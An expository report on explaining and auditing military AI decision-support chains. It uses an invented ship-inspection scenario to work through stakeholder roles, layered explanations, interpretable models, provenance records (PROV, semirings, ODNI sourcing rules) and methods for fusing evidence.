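A complete account of the chain would be far too long for someone who has only a minute to read it. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles: building a system, operating it, deciding whether to act on its advice, being affected by the decision, appearing in the training data, and examining the system afterwards. In their military scenario, analysts operate the system, a mission commander decides whether to engage a target, and a tribunal may later examine the order. People in similar roles would ask for explanations of the ship recommendation.

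The duty officer operating the system has one minute left and needs to know why the ships are ranked in this order and what could reverse it: "Ship A ranks first by a narrow margin because a database entry lists it as naval. Without that entry, Ship B would rank first." It also helps the officer to know how much the inputs can change before the ranking does. Ship A stays first as long as its probability is above 0.80, if nothing else changes, and as long as its flight time is below 43 minutes, if only that changes.

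The commander needs to know what the recommendation leaves out to be able to overrule it for a good reason. Ship B has a 40% probability of being military, and it will go uninspected for at least 40 minutes if the aircraft flies to Ship A. The formula uses probability and flight time but not what either ship could do, so a ship beside a cable gets no extra priority.

The engineer wants all the details the officer has no time for: the 0.80 and 0.70 from the classifiers, the record, the track, the 0.86, the software versions and the original inputs, all in a form the engineer can use for a rerun. The most useful fact for diagnosis is that changing only the record reverses the order.

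If the inspection ended in gunfire, a lawyer would ask what the people involved knew and whether they acted lawfully on it. Evidence against the recommendation would then matter as much as evidence for it. The lawyer would ask whether the officer saw that the image classifier gave 0.20 for civilian and that the database had previously listed a cargo vessel. The lawyer would also need the rules in force that night, the name of the person who approved the action, and the conditions under which the system had been tested.

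The investigator, working months later, may know what the ship really was. They first need to know who changed the record, when, and on what evidence, and they also need the chain of components as it was that night. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that a system must either store its explanations with its decisions or be able to generate identical ones later. For "what if" tests, it must also respond as it would have at the time. After a change of language model like the one in Maven, such tests require keeping the old model in working order.

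The crew of Ship A has the most at stake but will probably receive no explanation, because an enemy crew could use one to avoid detection.

Roles are only a rough guide to these needs. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticizes role-based schemes for treating roles as fairly fixed, and says that an auditor may want the same detail as a developer. The officer who has one minute to read an explanation at night may also have an hour to study the log the next morning.

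### Layered explanation

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, propose a single "explanation object" that holds everything and from which each person takes what they need. Traceability, the bottom of its three layers, ties the explanation to the model's internal states. Justification links those states to meaningful features to show that the system "did the right thing". Assurance refers to policy or background knowledge to give confidence in the system more generally.

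The example given is a program that recognises wildlife, explained in three layers. The bottom layer highlights the parts of a photograph that led to the label "gorilla". The middle layer names those parts as features of a gorilla, and the top layer shows that the program does not label photographs of humans as gorillas. Traceability here means looking inside a single model, which is narrower than following a recommendation through a whole chain of components.

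Users would read the layers from the top. In a U.S. Army Research Laboratory article, *Army researchers enhance AI critical to Soldier-machine teamwork* (2020), Preece describes explanations that go from high-level rationales down to details of how the system reached its decision. The officer would first read "Ship A first, narrowly, because of its naval record". Opening that line would show the intermediate outputs, and opening the 0.80 score would show which parts of the photograph raised it. A chain of models needs the middle layer of intermediate outputs, which the gorilla example lacks because it has only one model.

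*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Braines and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to coalitions, where different countries may own the components. Data sources are at the bottom of the architecture. Above them, one stage recognises objects and relationships, the next fuses these into an estimate of the current situation, and the last predicts what could follow. Results pass up through the stages, and corrections and new sensor tasks pass back down. People can ask the upper stages for explanations and can also add their own knowledge, which the paper calls "tellability".

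Three vignettes illustrate the design. In the first, people, neural networks and logic-based programs exchange findings and their uncertainty. In the second, a headquarters with no people in it is placed in a dangerous forward area. Its "virtual staff officers" work with human counterparts further back, and humans make the key final decisions. In the third, the coalition uses civilian cameras and number-plate readers in a large city.

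A further example shows why the explanation has to cover fusion. Software analysing video from a marketplace camera detects what looks like violence. The system then fetches sound recordings and finds rhythmic chanting, and the video and sound together indicate a harmless local dance. The bottom layer of the explanation would show which movements and sounds affected the conclusion, the middle layer what they mean together, and the top layer that the system had evaluated both aggressive and harmless possibilities. An explanation of the video classifier alone would show what triggered the alarm but not why it was false. In one version of the example, a person with local knowledge has to recognise the dance.

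The researchers had built some of the components. Preece, Braines and colleagues cite a pilot study on detecting violence in video, a neural network that feeds a logic program, and a method for separating the roles of movement and still features. In a separate integration experiment, researchers combined video, still images, map data and weather data and generated "why" explanations for analysts. The forward headquarters and the coalition-wide system were proposals, and the 2019 paper reports no test of layered explanations on users. In 2020 the U.S. Army Research Laboratory still described the integration of human and machine agents as limited.

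### When every component has an explanation

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) is a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. It states that a system with several layers needs transparency at each layer and in their combination, which it calls "highly challenging".

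One of its cases concerns a submarine whose software cannot classify a nearby vessel as civilian or military. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a score, show that an object at the bow raised the military score. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders a dive to avoid a collision. The screens are mock-ups, but the paper also presents real heatmaps for one specially chosen photograph. For that photograph, the classifier gave 28% to "training ship", a rather civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat". The case supports the first half of the claim, because the officer needed an explanation of the classifier itself. Knowing only that the assessment depended on the photograph would not have revealed the harpoon.

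The second half needs a different test. Suppose a navy sold Ship A to a fishing company ten years ago, and the company kept the old radar. These outputs and explanations are invented, and every explanation is correct.

| Component | Output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.95 military | Hull and mast match a patrol boat |
| Emission classifier | 0.90 military radar | Pulses match a naval radar |
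| Database record | "Naval vessel" | A shipyard built this hull for a navy |
| Fusion step | 0.96 military | All three inputs point the same way |
| Ranking model | Ship A first | 0.96 / 40 = 0.024, against 0.020 for Ship B |

The officer asks what evidence there is that a navy operates this ship today. There is none, but the officer can't tell that from the table. The first three components use "military" to describe what the ship and its equipment were built as, while the rule about which ships are worth checking uses it to describe who operates them now. The fusion step only combines numbers, and its explanation accurately describes how. The missing information is about the connections between components, which no single supplier's explanation covers.

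The white paper's claim therefore holds. An explanation of the combination has to state how each component uses the outputs it receives, and which outputs made the difference between Ship A and Ship B. The submarine screen does part of this by showing that the label "fishing boat" would lead to a collision rule and the label "warship" to a predicted attack.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a design that would make such explanations possible. A logic-based program that people can inspect makes the main decisions, neural networks do only narrow jobs such as recognising objects, and all information goes to one central explainer. The explainer would therefore receive every output in the table, but the designers would still have to define "military".

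### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against adding explanations to opaque models. Such an explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time misrepresents it in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which.

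Even an imitation that gives the same answers may base them on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a secret scoring program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The simple model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Heatmaps can also fail to show why a network chose one label over another. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. The whaling-ship maps do differ between the two labels, but they only locate the harpoon, so the officer still has to guess that the network treated it like a gun.

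Rudin instead proposes models that people can follow from the start, such as short lists of rules or simple point scores. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using fewer factors also reduces data-entry mistakes. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. These networks have so far been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

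Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that should be tested like any other. Researchers once gave that label to attention mechanisms, the parts of a language network that weight some words more than others, but later studies cast doubt on it. Rudin's objection also does not apply to a log of the ranking model's division, because the log records the calculation itself and involves no second model.

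How far a military chain can follow Rudin's advice depends first on the component. The argument is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, which the middle of the chain handles. The fusion step and the ranking model use only a few probabilities, a record and a flight time, so their designers have little reason to choose an opaque model. Image classifiers are harder to make interpretable, and a method that works on sparrows may not work on ships in fog. Rudin's article offers no replacement for a general-purpose language model, so it is safer to keep the language model out of the ranking and let users check its summary against the numbers.

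When components come from several makers, some makers may keep theirs secret. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that their owners keep secret, and a model can be both. A supplier could sell a simple list of rules and still refuse to show it. An open-weight language model's parameters are public but too complicated to follow. Making every component interpretable would also not fix the connections between them. A network that compares ships with known examples would correctly match the fishing company's boat to a patrol boat, and the chain would still recommend it for the wrong reason.

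The buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. One of Rudin's proposals would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. A defence ministry could demand this comparison for fusion and ranking. It could still require suppliers that keep their models secret to define every output, store intermediate results and provide the means to rerun old cases. A line in the classifier's documentation defining "military" as "built for a navy" would have been enough to expose the error in the case of the former patrol boat.

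## Recording where each part of a recommendation came from

An officer can learn from a supplier's documentation what "military" means, but not who changed Ship A's database record from "cargo vessel" to "naval vessel". Finding that out requires provenance, the record of which data, components and people produced an output, and when. The provenance of tonight's recommendation lists the photograph, the radar pulses, the database record and the track. Attribution estimates, as numbers, how much each of those inputs contributed. A headquarters can keep provenance without attempting attribution, but attribution requires a record of the inputs.

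### The PROV model

The most widely used vocabulary for such records comes from W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes a model general enough to cover web pages, cars and paintings, so that very different systems can export their records into one common form. That suits a military chain whose components come from several makers. The model has three basic types:

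- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the photograph, the score of 0.80 or the written summary.
- An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. Classifying a photograph is an activity, and so is typing in a record.
- An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. It can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", changing one of them produces a new entity. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge count as two entities, and driving is the activity that turns one into the other. Likewise, the "cargo vessel" entry and the "naval vessel" entry are two entities, and the second is a revision of the first. A database that overwrites the old entry destroys the evidence that anything changed.

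Seven relations connect the three types.

| PROV's name | Meaning | In the ship example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity begins to use an entity | The fusion step reads the image score |
| Generation | An activity finishes producing an entity | The fusion step puts out 0.86 |
| Communication | One activity uses what another produced | Ranking follows from fusion |
| Derivation | One entity comes from another | The "naval vessel" entry revises the "cargo vessel" entry |
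| Attribution | An entity has an agent as its author or maker | The new entry is a certain clerk's |
| Association | An agent has a role in an activity | The fusion program carries out the fusion |
| Delegation | An agent acts on behalf of another | The clerk acts for the database office |

In PROV, "attribution" means authorship and involves no numbers, so a supplier that promises it in this sense is not offering to say how much each input mattered.

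Here is a record for the recommendation that ranked Ship A first, with a fused probability of 0.86. The dates and version numbers are invented, and the dates are in 2026 unless stated otherwise.

| Output | Made by | Made from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Satellite | Direct observation | 2 June, 14:10 |
| Image score, 0.80 military | Image classifier, version 2.3 | Photograph | 2 June, 14:25 |
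| First database entry, "cargo vessel" | Clerk 1 | Port register | 11 March 2019 |
| Second database entry, "naval vessel" | Clerk 2 | First entry, no other source given | 2 June, 16:30 |
| Recording of radar pulses | Coastal receiver | Direct observation | 3 June, 01:40 |
| Emission score, 0.70 military radar | Emission classifier, version 1.7 | Recording | 3 June, 01:42 |
| Track of Ship A | Tracker, version 4.1 | Coastal radar reports | 3 June, 01:54 |
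| Fused probability, 0.86 | Fusion step, version 3.0 | Both scores, second entry, track | 3 June, 01:55 |
| Ranked list, Ship A first | Ranking model, version 5 | Fused probabilities and tracks of both ships | 3 June, 01:56 |
| Written summary | Language model, version of 12 May | Ranked list, fused probability, second entry | 3 June, 01:57 |

An investigator can use this table to trace the summary back through each step. The summary came from the ranked list, which came from the 0.86, which came partly from an entry that Clerk 2 made the previous afternoon without naming a source. If Clerk 2 turns out to have mistyped ten entries that afternoon, an engineer can also follow the links forwards from those entries to every recommendation that used any of them.

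Unlike the scores, the dates also show that the photograph was 11 hours and 45 minutes old when the fusion step used its score. A ship moving at 12 knots covers 141 nautical miles in that time, so somebody should check that the vessel in the photograph is the one on the track.

This record also helps when the officer's conclusion goes back into the database and creates a loop. If the system records that the new entry derives from the summary, next week's fusion step can filter out its own earlier output. PROV can also describe the provenance of a provenance record, so an investigator can check who wrote the log and whether they wrote it after the event.

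Derivation is the weakest of the seven relations, as W3C acknowledges. A new entity derives from a used one only if the used one influenced it in some way, and PROV leaves it to others to establish whether it did. If an artist mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas, for example, the activity of painting used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the table records that the language model read the second database entry, but it cannot show whether any sentence in the summary would have been different without it.

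### Calculating with provenance

An officer who learns at 02:10 that the database entry is unreliable urgently needs to know whether the recommendation still stands. The list of inputs doesn't show this, because the recommendation may not need all of them. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, developed a way to calculate the answer. Their method gives each item in a database a symbol and carries the symbols through every operation along with the data. It multiplies the symbols of two items when an operation needs both, and adds them when either would do. A 0 stands for an absent item, and a 1 for an item that is present and that nobody needs to track.

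A semiring is any set of values with an addition and a multiplication in which sums can be taken in any order, multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0. Subtraction need not exist. The semirings used here are commutative, which means the order of multiplication does not matter either. Green and colleagues show that the usual ways of rearranging a query built from standard database operations preserve its result if and only if the symbols obey these rules.

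Suppose the headquarters replaces its fusion step with a fixed rule. The rule accepts Ship A as military if the image and the emissions agree on it or if a database record supports it, and it also needs a track, because an aircraft cannot inspect a ship that nobody can locate. Writing i for the image result, e for the emissions, d for the database record and t for the track gives

(i·e + d)·t = i·e·t + d·t.

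Each term on the right is enough by itself to support the recommendation. Withdrawing the database record sets d to 0, which leaves i·e·t, so the recommendation is still supported. If the emissions then turn out to come from another ship, e also becomes 0, and the recommendation loses its remaining support. Withdrawing the track alone would have removed all support, because t is in both terms.

A stricter rule that needed all four inputs would give i·e·d·t. It has the same list of inputs as the first rule but fails if anyone withdraws d. Green and colleagues make the same point with two query results that share a list of contributing items, although each could be produced from a different one of those items alone. They call their notion "how-provenance" because it shows how the items contributed as well as which ones did. In the retrospective talk *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*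 (2017), Tannen, one of Green's co-authors, compares tracking only joint use to keeping a log. Most audit trails in military software are presumably logs of this kind.

Once a system has stored the expression, it can answer other questions by changing the values of the symbols and the meanings of the two operations. If every symbol is 1 and the arithmetic is ordinary, the expression gives (1·1 + 1)·1 = 2, the number of separate lines of support. To find the age of the evidence, the system takes the older part of each product and the newer part of each sum. With the times in the table, the line through the image and the emissions is 11 hours and 45 minutes old and the line through the database entry is 9 hours and 25 minutes old, so the result is 9 hours and 25 minutes. That figure is misleading because it measures the time since the clerk typed the entry, and the clerk may have copied a fact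 that was already ten years old. A useful record therefore needs the date of the information as well as the date of the entry.

Tannen also shows how to give each result a confidence score by multiplying the scores within each line of evidence and keeping the highest product. If the image, the emissions and the track each have a confidence of 0.9 and the database entry has 0.6, the first line scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 and the second 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the recommendation gets 0.729. This method gives no extra credit when two lines agree, so it can't replace combining evidence.

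### Who may see the support

This method is most useful to an armed force for handling secrecy. *Annotated XML* (Foster, Green and Tannen, 2008) replaces the symbols with security levels: public, confidential, secret and top secret. A reader needs clearance for every part of a product, so the product takes the highest level among its parts. A sum takes the lowest level among its alternatives, because clearance for one of them is enough.

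Let the image be secret, the emissions top secret, the database record confidential and the track secret. The calculation runs as follows:

1. i·e takes the higher of secret and top secret, which is top secret.
2. i·e + d takes the lower of top secret and confidential, which is confidential.
3. (i·e + d)·t takes the higher of confidential and secret, which is secret.

An officer cleared to secret can therefore see one complete line of support, the database record together with the track, while an officer cleared only to confidential can see none. If somebody withdraws the database record, the result's classification rises to top secret. The recommendation still stands, but the officer cleared to secret can no longer see a complete line of support for it.

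The example also shows the method's limits. The line the officer can see relies on Clerk 2's unsourced entry, while the two sensor results that might confirm or contradict it are partly hidden from the officer. "Sufficient" here means sufficient under the rule, which doesn't measure how good the evidence is. Even telling the officer that a second, hidden line exists may reveal that somebody can intercept the ship's radar.

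Using a language model complicates classification further. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued a directive on AI in those agencies, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It covers models that could reasonably reveal classified data they have been exposed to. By default, such a model's output takes the highest classification of all that data, although staff may mark it differently if existing guidance supports that. If the model that writes the summary has read all four inputs, its paragraph is top secret by default, even though the semiring calculation gives a classification of only secret. The obvious remedy is to have a separate copy of the model write the officer's version from the database record and the track alone.

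### Where the calculation stops

The expression (i·e + d)·t is exact because the rule uses only "and" and "or". A rule with "unless" is harder to handle. Suppose the headquarters accepts Ship A as military unless the port register lists a fishing licence for it. Withdrawing the licence would create a recommendation instead of removing one, and setting a symbol to 0 cannot express that. Tannen lists several partial extensions but says it was still unclear how to track negative information, including how to answer "why not?" questions, such as an officer asking why Ship B did not come first.

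Numerical fusion causes a different problem because the real fusion step takes all four inputs at once and returns 0.86, so its expression can record no more than i·e·d·t. Read literally, that expression means the result disappears if any input does, but a fusion step can usually return some probability from three inputs. Someone has to rerun the step to find out what the probability would be without the database record. Tannen names provenance for linear algebra, the mathematics inside most such models, as a current research target. Until that work matures, the exact method should be used for the databases and fixed rules in a chain, and the other components have to be tested by rerunning them.

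### How analysts cite their sources

Intelligence services recorded where their information came from long before they had classifiers. In the United States the main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which the Federation of American Scientists' index dates to January 2015. It requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The note gives the originator, an identifier that lets a cleared reader find the source, the date, and the classification of both the extracted information and the whole document. Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form, which makes it easier to notice when two reports go back to the same informant.

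The directive also calls for a description of each source's quality, which can cover the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance that an adversary planted it. A description is necessary when the information is much older or newer than the document it appears in, which is the weakness of Clerk 2's entry. Many NATO forces also grade the reliability of the source with a letter from A to F and the credibility of the information with a digit from 1 to 6. With separate grades, an analyst can record that a reliable source passed on a doubtful rumour. A classifier score of 0.80 fits neither scale because it describes one output, not how often the classifier has been right.

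The directive goes further than PROV in one respect, by distinguishing sources according to their importance. Endnotes are for sources that a judgement depends on, and analysts may list background material separately. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement identifying which sources matter most to the main judgements and where they conflict. This amounts to attribution in words, based on an analyst's judgement rather than a calculation. Under the directive, analysts should also avoid exhaustive lists, but a machine log is by nature exhaustive. A chain that feeds into intelligence reports therefore needs both the full record and a person or program to pick out the few entries worth a reader's time.

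If a crisis or a military operation leaves no time for sourcing, analysts can issue the product first and add the sources within 30 days. In the 38-day campaign against Iran, an assessment from the first week could therefore have gone without endnotes until the last week. For a source such as a phone call or a chat session, the agency must keep a record for at least a year. The directive covers only analytic products that agencies designate, and it is not at all clear that a ranked list on a targeting screen is one of them.

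Newer rules extend this to software. Federal News Network reports that a standard signed in December 2024 sets out how agencies must cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI. The AI directive, signed in January 2025 and amended since, orders agencies to track the provenance of every model throughout its life and to enter the model in a central registry. It also requires them to keep data traceable from a model's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". A record needs both the registry entry and the traceable data. For example, the registry might identify version 2.3 of an image classifier, and the traceability rule would link that version to a particular photograph. Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance through a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational needs prevent it.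 These qualifications leave considerable discretion to an agency that is short of time.

### Turning the record into an explanation

An officer with a minute to spare will not read a ten-row table, let alone a real log. A program can turn the links into sentences by using a template, which is a fixed sentence with gaps to fill from the record: "The ranking of Ship A used a database entry by Clerk 2, made on 2 June at 16:30, with no source given." The program copies the date and the name from the log, so it cannot invent them. PLEAD, a British research project, used PROV records in this way to explain automated decisions such as those on loan applications.

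The log is enough to justify writing in the template that a result "used" an entry. Writing that the result occurred "because of" the entry would also require evidence that the entry changed the result, such as a rerun with the old entry. Using "because" for every link would produce fluent explanations that are sometimes unfaithful, even if the log were entirely correct.

CISpaces, a tool for intelligence analysts, uses provenance to support arguments. *CISpaces.org*, by Cerutti, Norman and Toniolo, presents a version that draws facts from social media, helps analysts build and test hypotheses, records how they formed them, and writes an intelligence report. It reasons with argument patterns that hold until somebody raises a good objection. In the ship example, the pattern might be "a person in a position to know says the ship is naval, so the ship is naval". The natural objection is to ask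 whether Clerk 2 was in a position to know, and the provenance record contains the information needed to raise it. Such an objection is more useful to an officer than a list of sources because it shows what to check.

In an experiment, intelligence analysts compared CISpaces with the software they already used. The developers concluded that CISpaces' methods improve analysis and that the analysts would be inclined to adopt it, though they also found drawbacks. Because the tool combines argument, structured requests for information from groups of people, and provenance, a good result for the whole tool doesn't establish that the provenance records helped anyone reach a correct conclusion.

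### Breaks in the record

Links are most often lost when people enter data by hand. Clerk 2 may have had a good reason for typing "naval vessel", such as a phone call from the port, but did not record it. The record also will not lead to a correction that an analyst keeps in a separate system the chain never reads. Software can refuse an entry without a source, but people in a hurry will then type "see file", so the form also has to make a real reference quicker to enter than a fake one.

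Allies break links deliberately. A partner may pass on the emission score of 0.70 but withhold the recording, because it would reveal what the partner's receivers can pick up. US agencies partly address this problem with tearlines, which are versions of a report for readers with lower clearance. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects the source. Under Directive 206, one type of source identifier is unclassified and can stay in the document after everything else about the source has been removed. If two allied reports carry the same identifier, a reader can tell that they share a source without learning what it is. This works only if the allies use a common set of identifiers and do not remove them.

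For a proprietary model, the record may contain only a version number, such as 2.3. The buyer may not know what photographs the supplier trained the model on, or whether the supplier has changed the model without changing that number. The AI directive instructs officials to set minimum standards for documenting training data, including for models that agencies buy. A contract would still have to require the supplier to provide this documentation.

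Recording provenance takes extra storage, though this is probably not the deciding factor. Tannen gives an overhead of about 30% for ORCHESTRA, a research system that tracked provenance with these methods. Sensors quickly increase the amount to store. A coastal radar that reports each ship's position every minute produces 1,440 reports per ship a day, or 288,000 for 200 ships, before any component processes them. W3C lets each application choose its level of detail, so a headquarters could log an hour of reports as one entity. That would save a great deal of space, but the headquarters could no longer find the single report at which the tracker mixed up two ships.

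The hardest limit is that a provenance record shows only what the chain used, and this would remain true even with unlimited storage and no secrets. If a second satellite photographed Ship A at 22:00 with fishing nets across its deck, but the image never reached the classifier, every line of the record in the table would still be correct and none would mention the nets. Directive 206 doesn't help, because under it, analysts should not list references merely to show how widely they searched.

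A headquarters can narrow the gap by recording searches as separate activities. The log would then show that someone asked for all images of Ship A from the past 24 hours, that the catalogue returned two, and that the classifier received one. An investigator would at least know to open the other. The log would still omit images that the catalogue did not hold and questions that nobody asked. In its standards, ODNI expects analysts to identify critical gaps in their information. To do that, they have to know what evidence a fishing boat or a warship ought to have left.

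## Combining evidence from several sources

A fusion step must judge a report by comparing how often military and civilian ships would produce such evidence. If 60% of military ships off this coast and 10% of civilian ones would get an image score as high as Ship A's, such a score is six times as likely if the ship is military. Statisticians call this number, 6, the likelihood ratio.

The classifier's score of 0.80 differs from the ratio because it also depends on how common military ships were among the training photographs. If 40% of those ships were military, the odds were 2 to 3 before the classifier processed the photograph and 4 to 1 afterwards, which again gives a ratio of 6. Off this coast only one ship in five is military, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The same photograph raises them to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60% rather than 80%.

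Bayes' rule combines further reports by multiplying the odds by each ratio in turn. If the emissions have a ratio of 4 and the database record "naval vessel" a ratio of 5, the result is

1/4 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 30,

or 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Adds to the logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1/4 | −0.602 |
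| Image | 6 | +0.778 |
| Emissions | 4 | +0.602 |
| Database record | 5 | +0.699 |
| Result | 30 | +1.477 |

The right-hand column is an exact explanation of this step. Its entries sum to the result, and none of them depends on the order in which the reports arrived. Changes in percentage points do depend on that order. The image raises the probability by 40 points if it comes first (from 20% to 60%) but by only 14 if it comes last (from 83% to 97%).

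The same table can include evidence against the ship being military. A fishing licence with a ratio of 1/10 would subtract 1 from the logarithm and lower the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision support should show people the evidence for and against each option instead of giving them a recommendation to accept or reject. The table already contains that evidence for a fusion step of this kind.

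### When reports share a source

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent once the type of ship is known. Among military ships, a high image score must not make a "naval vessel" record more likely, and the same must hold among civilian ships. Suppose Clerk 2 typed "naval vessel" after looking at the same satellite photograph. The record then adds nothing to the image, so its ratio should be 1 instead of 5, and the odds fall to 6 to 1. If the operator at the coastal receiver was also unsure about the pulses and called them military only because of the image report, all the evidence comes from one photograph.

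| Where the reports came from | Odds | Probability | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate sources | 30 to 1 | 97% | Ship A |
| Record copied from the image | 6 to 1 | 86% | Ship A |
| Record and emissions report both copied from the image | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | Ship B |

In every row, the fusion step receives the numbers 6, 4 and 5, and the reports agree. Only the provenance record, which shows what each output was made from, distinguishes the three cases.

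Statistics on past cases can show that a system's probabilities are unreliable overall. If only 60% of the ships it rated 97% likely to be military turn out to be military, some of the reports it combined probably share a source. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a similar check for systems that estimate position, and treats a persistent mismatch as a sign that the designers overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise. The mismatch doesn't identify which of these they overlooked, or show whether the estimate for a particular ship is wrong.

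The same text describes how data streams come to depend on each other. One may already include measurements from the other, or both may reuse the same map or the same prior (the starting odds). A shared prior can make the result too cautious. Suppose three components each start from odds of 1 to 4 and pass on final odds of 1.5, 1 and 1.25 to 1. Multiplying these counts the low starting odds three times and gives 1.9 to 1, or 65%, although the correct answer for independent reports is 97%. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* therefore advises components to exchange the new information in their measurements, where possible, instead of complete estimates. In the ship example, they would pass on the factors 6, 4 and 5.

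### A cautious rule for unknown dependence

Often nobody knows how much two sources share. An ally may send a track of Ship A without revealing which radars it used, and one of them may be the headquarters' own. Engineers call a fusion method conservative if it also gives a bound on the error that is never too small, according to Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*. The best-known such method is covariance intersection. For two estimates of one quantity with variances A and B, it picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates the fused variance P from

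1/P = w/A + (1 − w)/B.

Variance is the average squared error, so 1/A measures an estimate's precision. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds the two precisions, whereas covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them. It combines the positions using the same weights, each multiplied by the precision of that position. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for any choice of w.

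*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates the rule with two estimates that both have variance 1. If they were independent, the fused variance would be 1/2. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1, because the second estimate could be a copy of the first.

Covariance intersection does gain precision when the sources have different strengths. Say one radar has a typical error of 1 km east to west and 3 km north to south, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a typical error of 1.3 km in both directions, compared with 3 km in each radar's weaker direction. Fusion that treats the radars' errors as independent would give 0.95 km.

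*State Estimation* describes the method's fused estimates as pessimistic, or overly cautious, because the method treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. An older paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016), works through a case in which the error bound is very conservative and proposes a less pessimistic alternative.

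For the ship, the same idea means averaging the three logarithms instead of adding them. However the weights are set, the odds can't rise above 1.5 to 1, the figure for the image alone. The cautious answer is therefore at most 60%, even if the three reports are independent and the right answer is 97%. In that case, the aircraft would fly to Ship B and leave a warship uninspected because nobody had recorded where the three reports came from. Even partial knowledge helps. Cros and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by using what is known about the errors that all the estimates share.

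### When sources contradict each other

Updating odds requires a likelihood ratio for every report, and there may be no data on how often a fishing boat sends out naval-looking pulses. Dempster-Shafer theory allows for this by leaving part of a report's mass uncommitted. Each report has a total mass of 1, which can be divided among single possibilities and sets of them. For an image report, the mass might be 0.6 on "military" and 0.4 on "military or civilian". The belief in "military" is then 0.6, the mass that supports it outright. Its plausibility is 1, because none of the mass contradicts it.

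To combine two reports, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass in one by every mass in the other and assigns each product to the overlap between the two sets. If the sets don't overlap, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses so that they sum to 1. Suppose a database record puts 0.5 on "civilian" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Combining it with the image gives 0.30 for military, 0.20 for civilian, 0.20 uncommitted and 0.30 in conflict. Dividing the first three by 0.70 gives about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. Engineers have used the method to recognise targets, for instance by combining infrared images with laser radar (*FDCT* (2025) mentions both Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer versions).

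In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh published a counterexample to Dempster's rule that people still argue about. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a brain tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, so 0.99 of the combined mass is in conflict. The rule discards that mass and rescales the remaining 0.01 to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it unlikely. The result would be the same if any other small positive number replaced 0.1, and *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) finds this independence from the inputs harder to accept than the result itself.

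Some alternative combination rules still multiply the sources' belief masses but handle the conflict differently. The figures for Smets's rule come from *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, and the rest come from *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*.

| Rule | Mass on tumour | What happens to the conflicting 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
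| Dempster | 1 | Disappears in the rescaling |
| Smets | 0.01 | Stays in the result, labelled as conflict |
| Yager | 0.01 | Moves to "any of the three" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.01 | 0.81 moves to "meningitis or concussion", and 0.09 to each of the other pairs |

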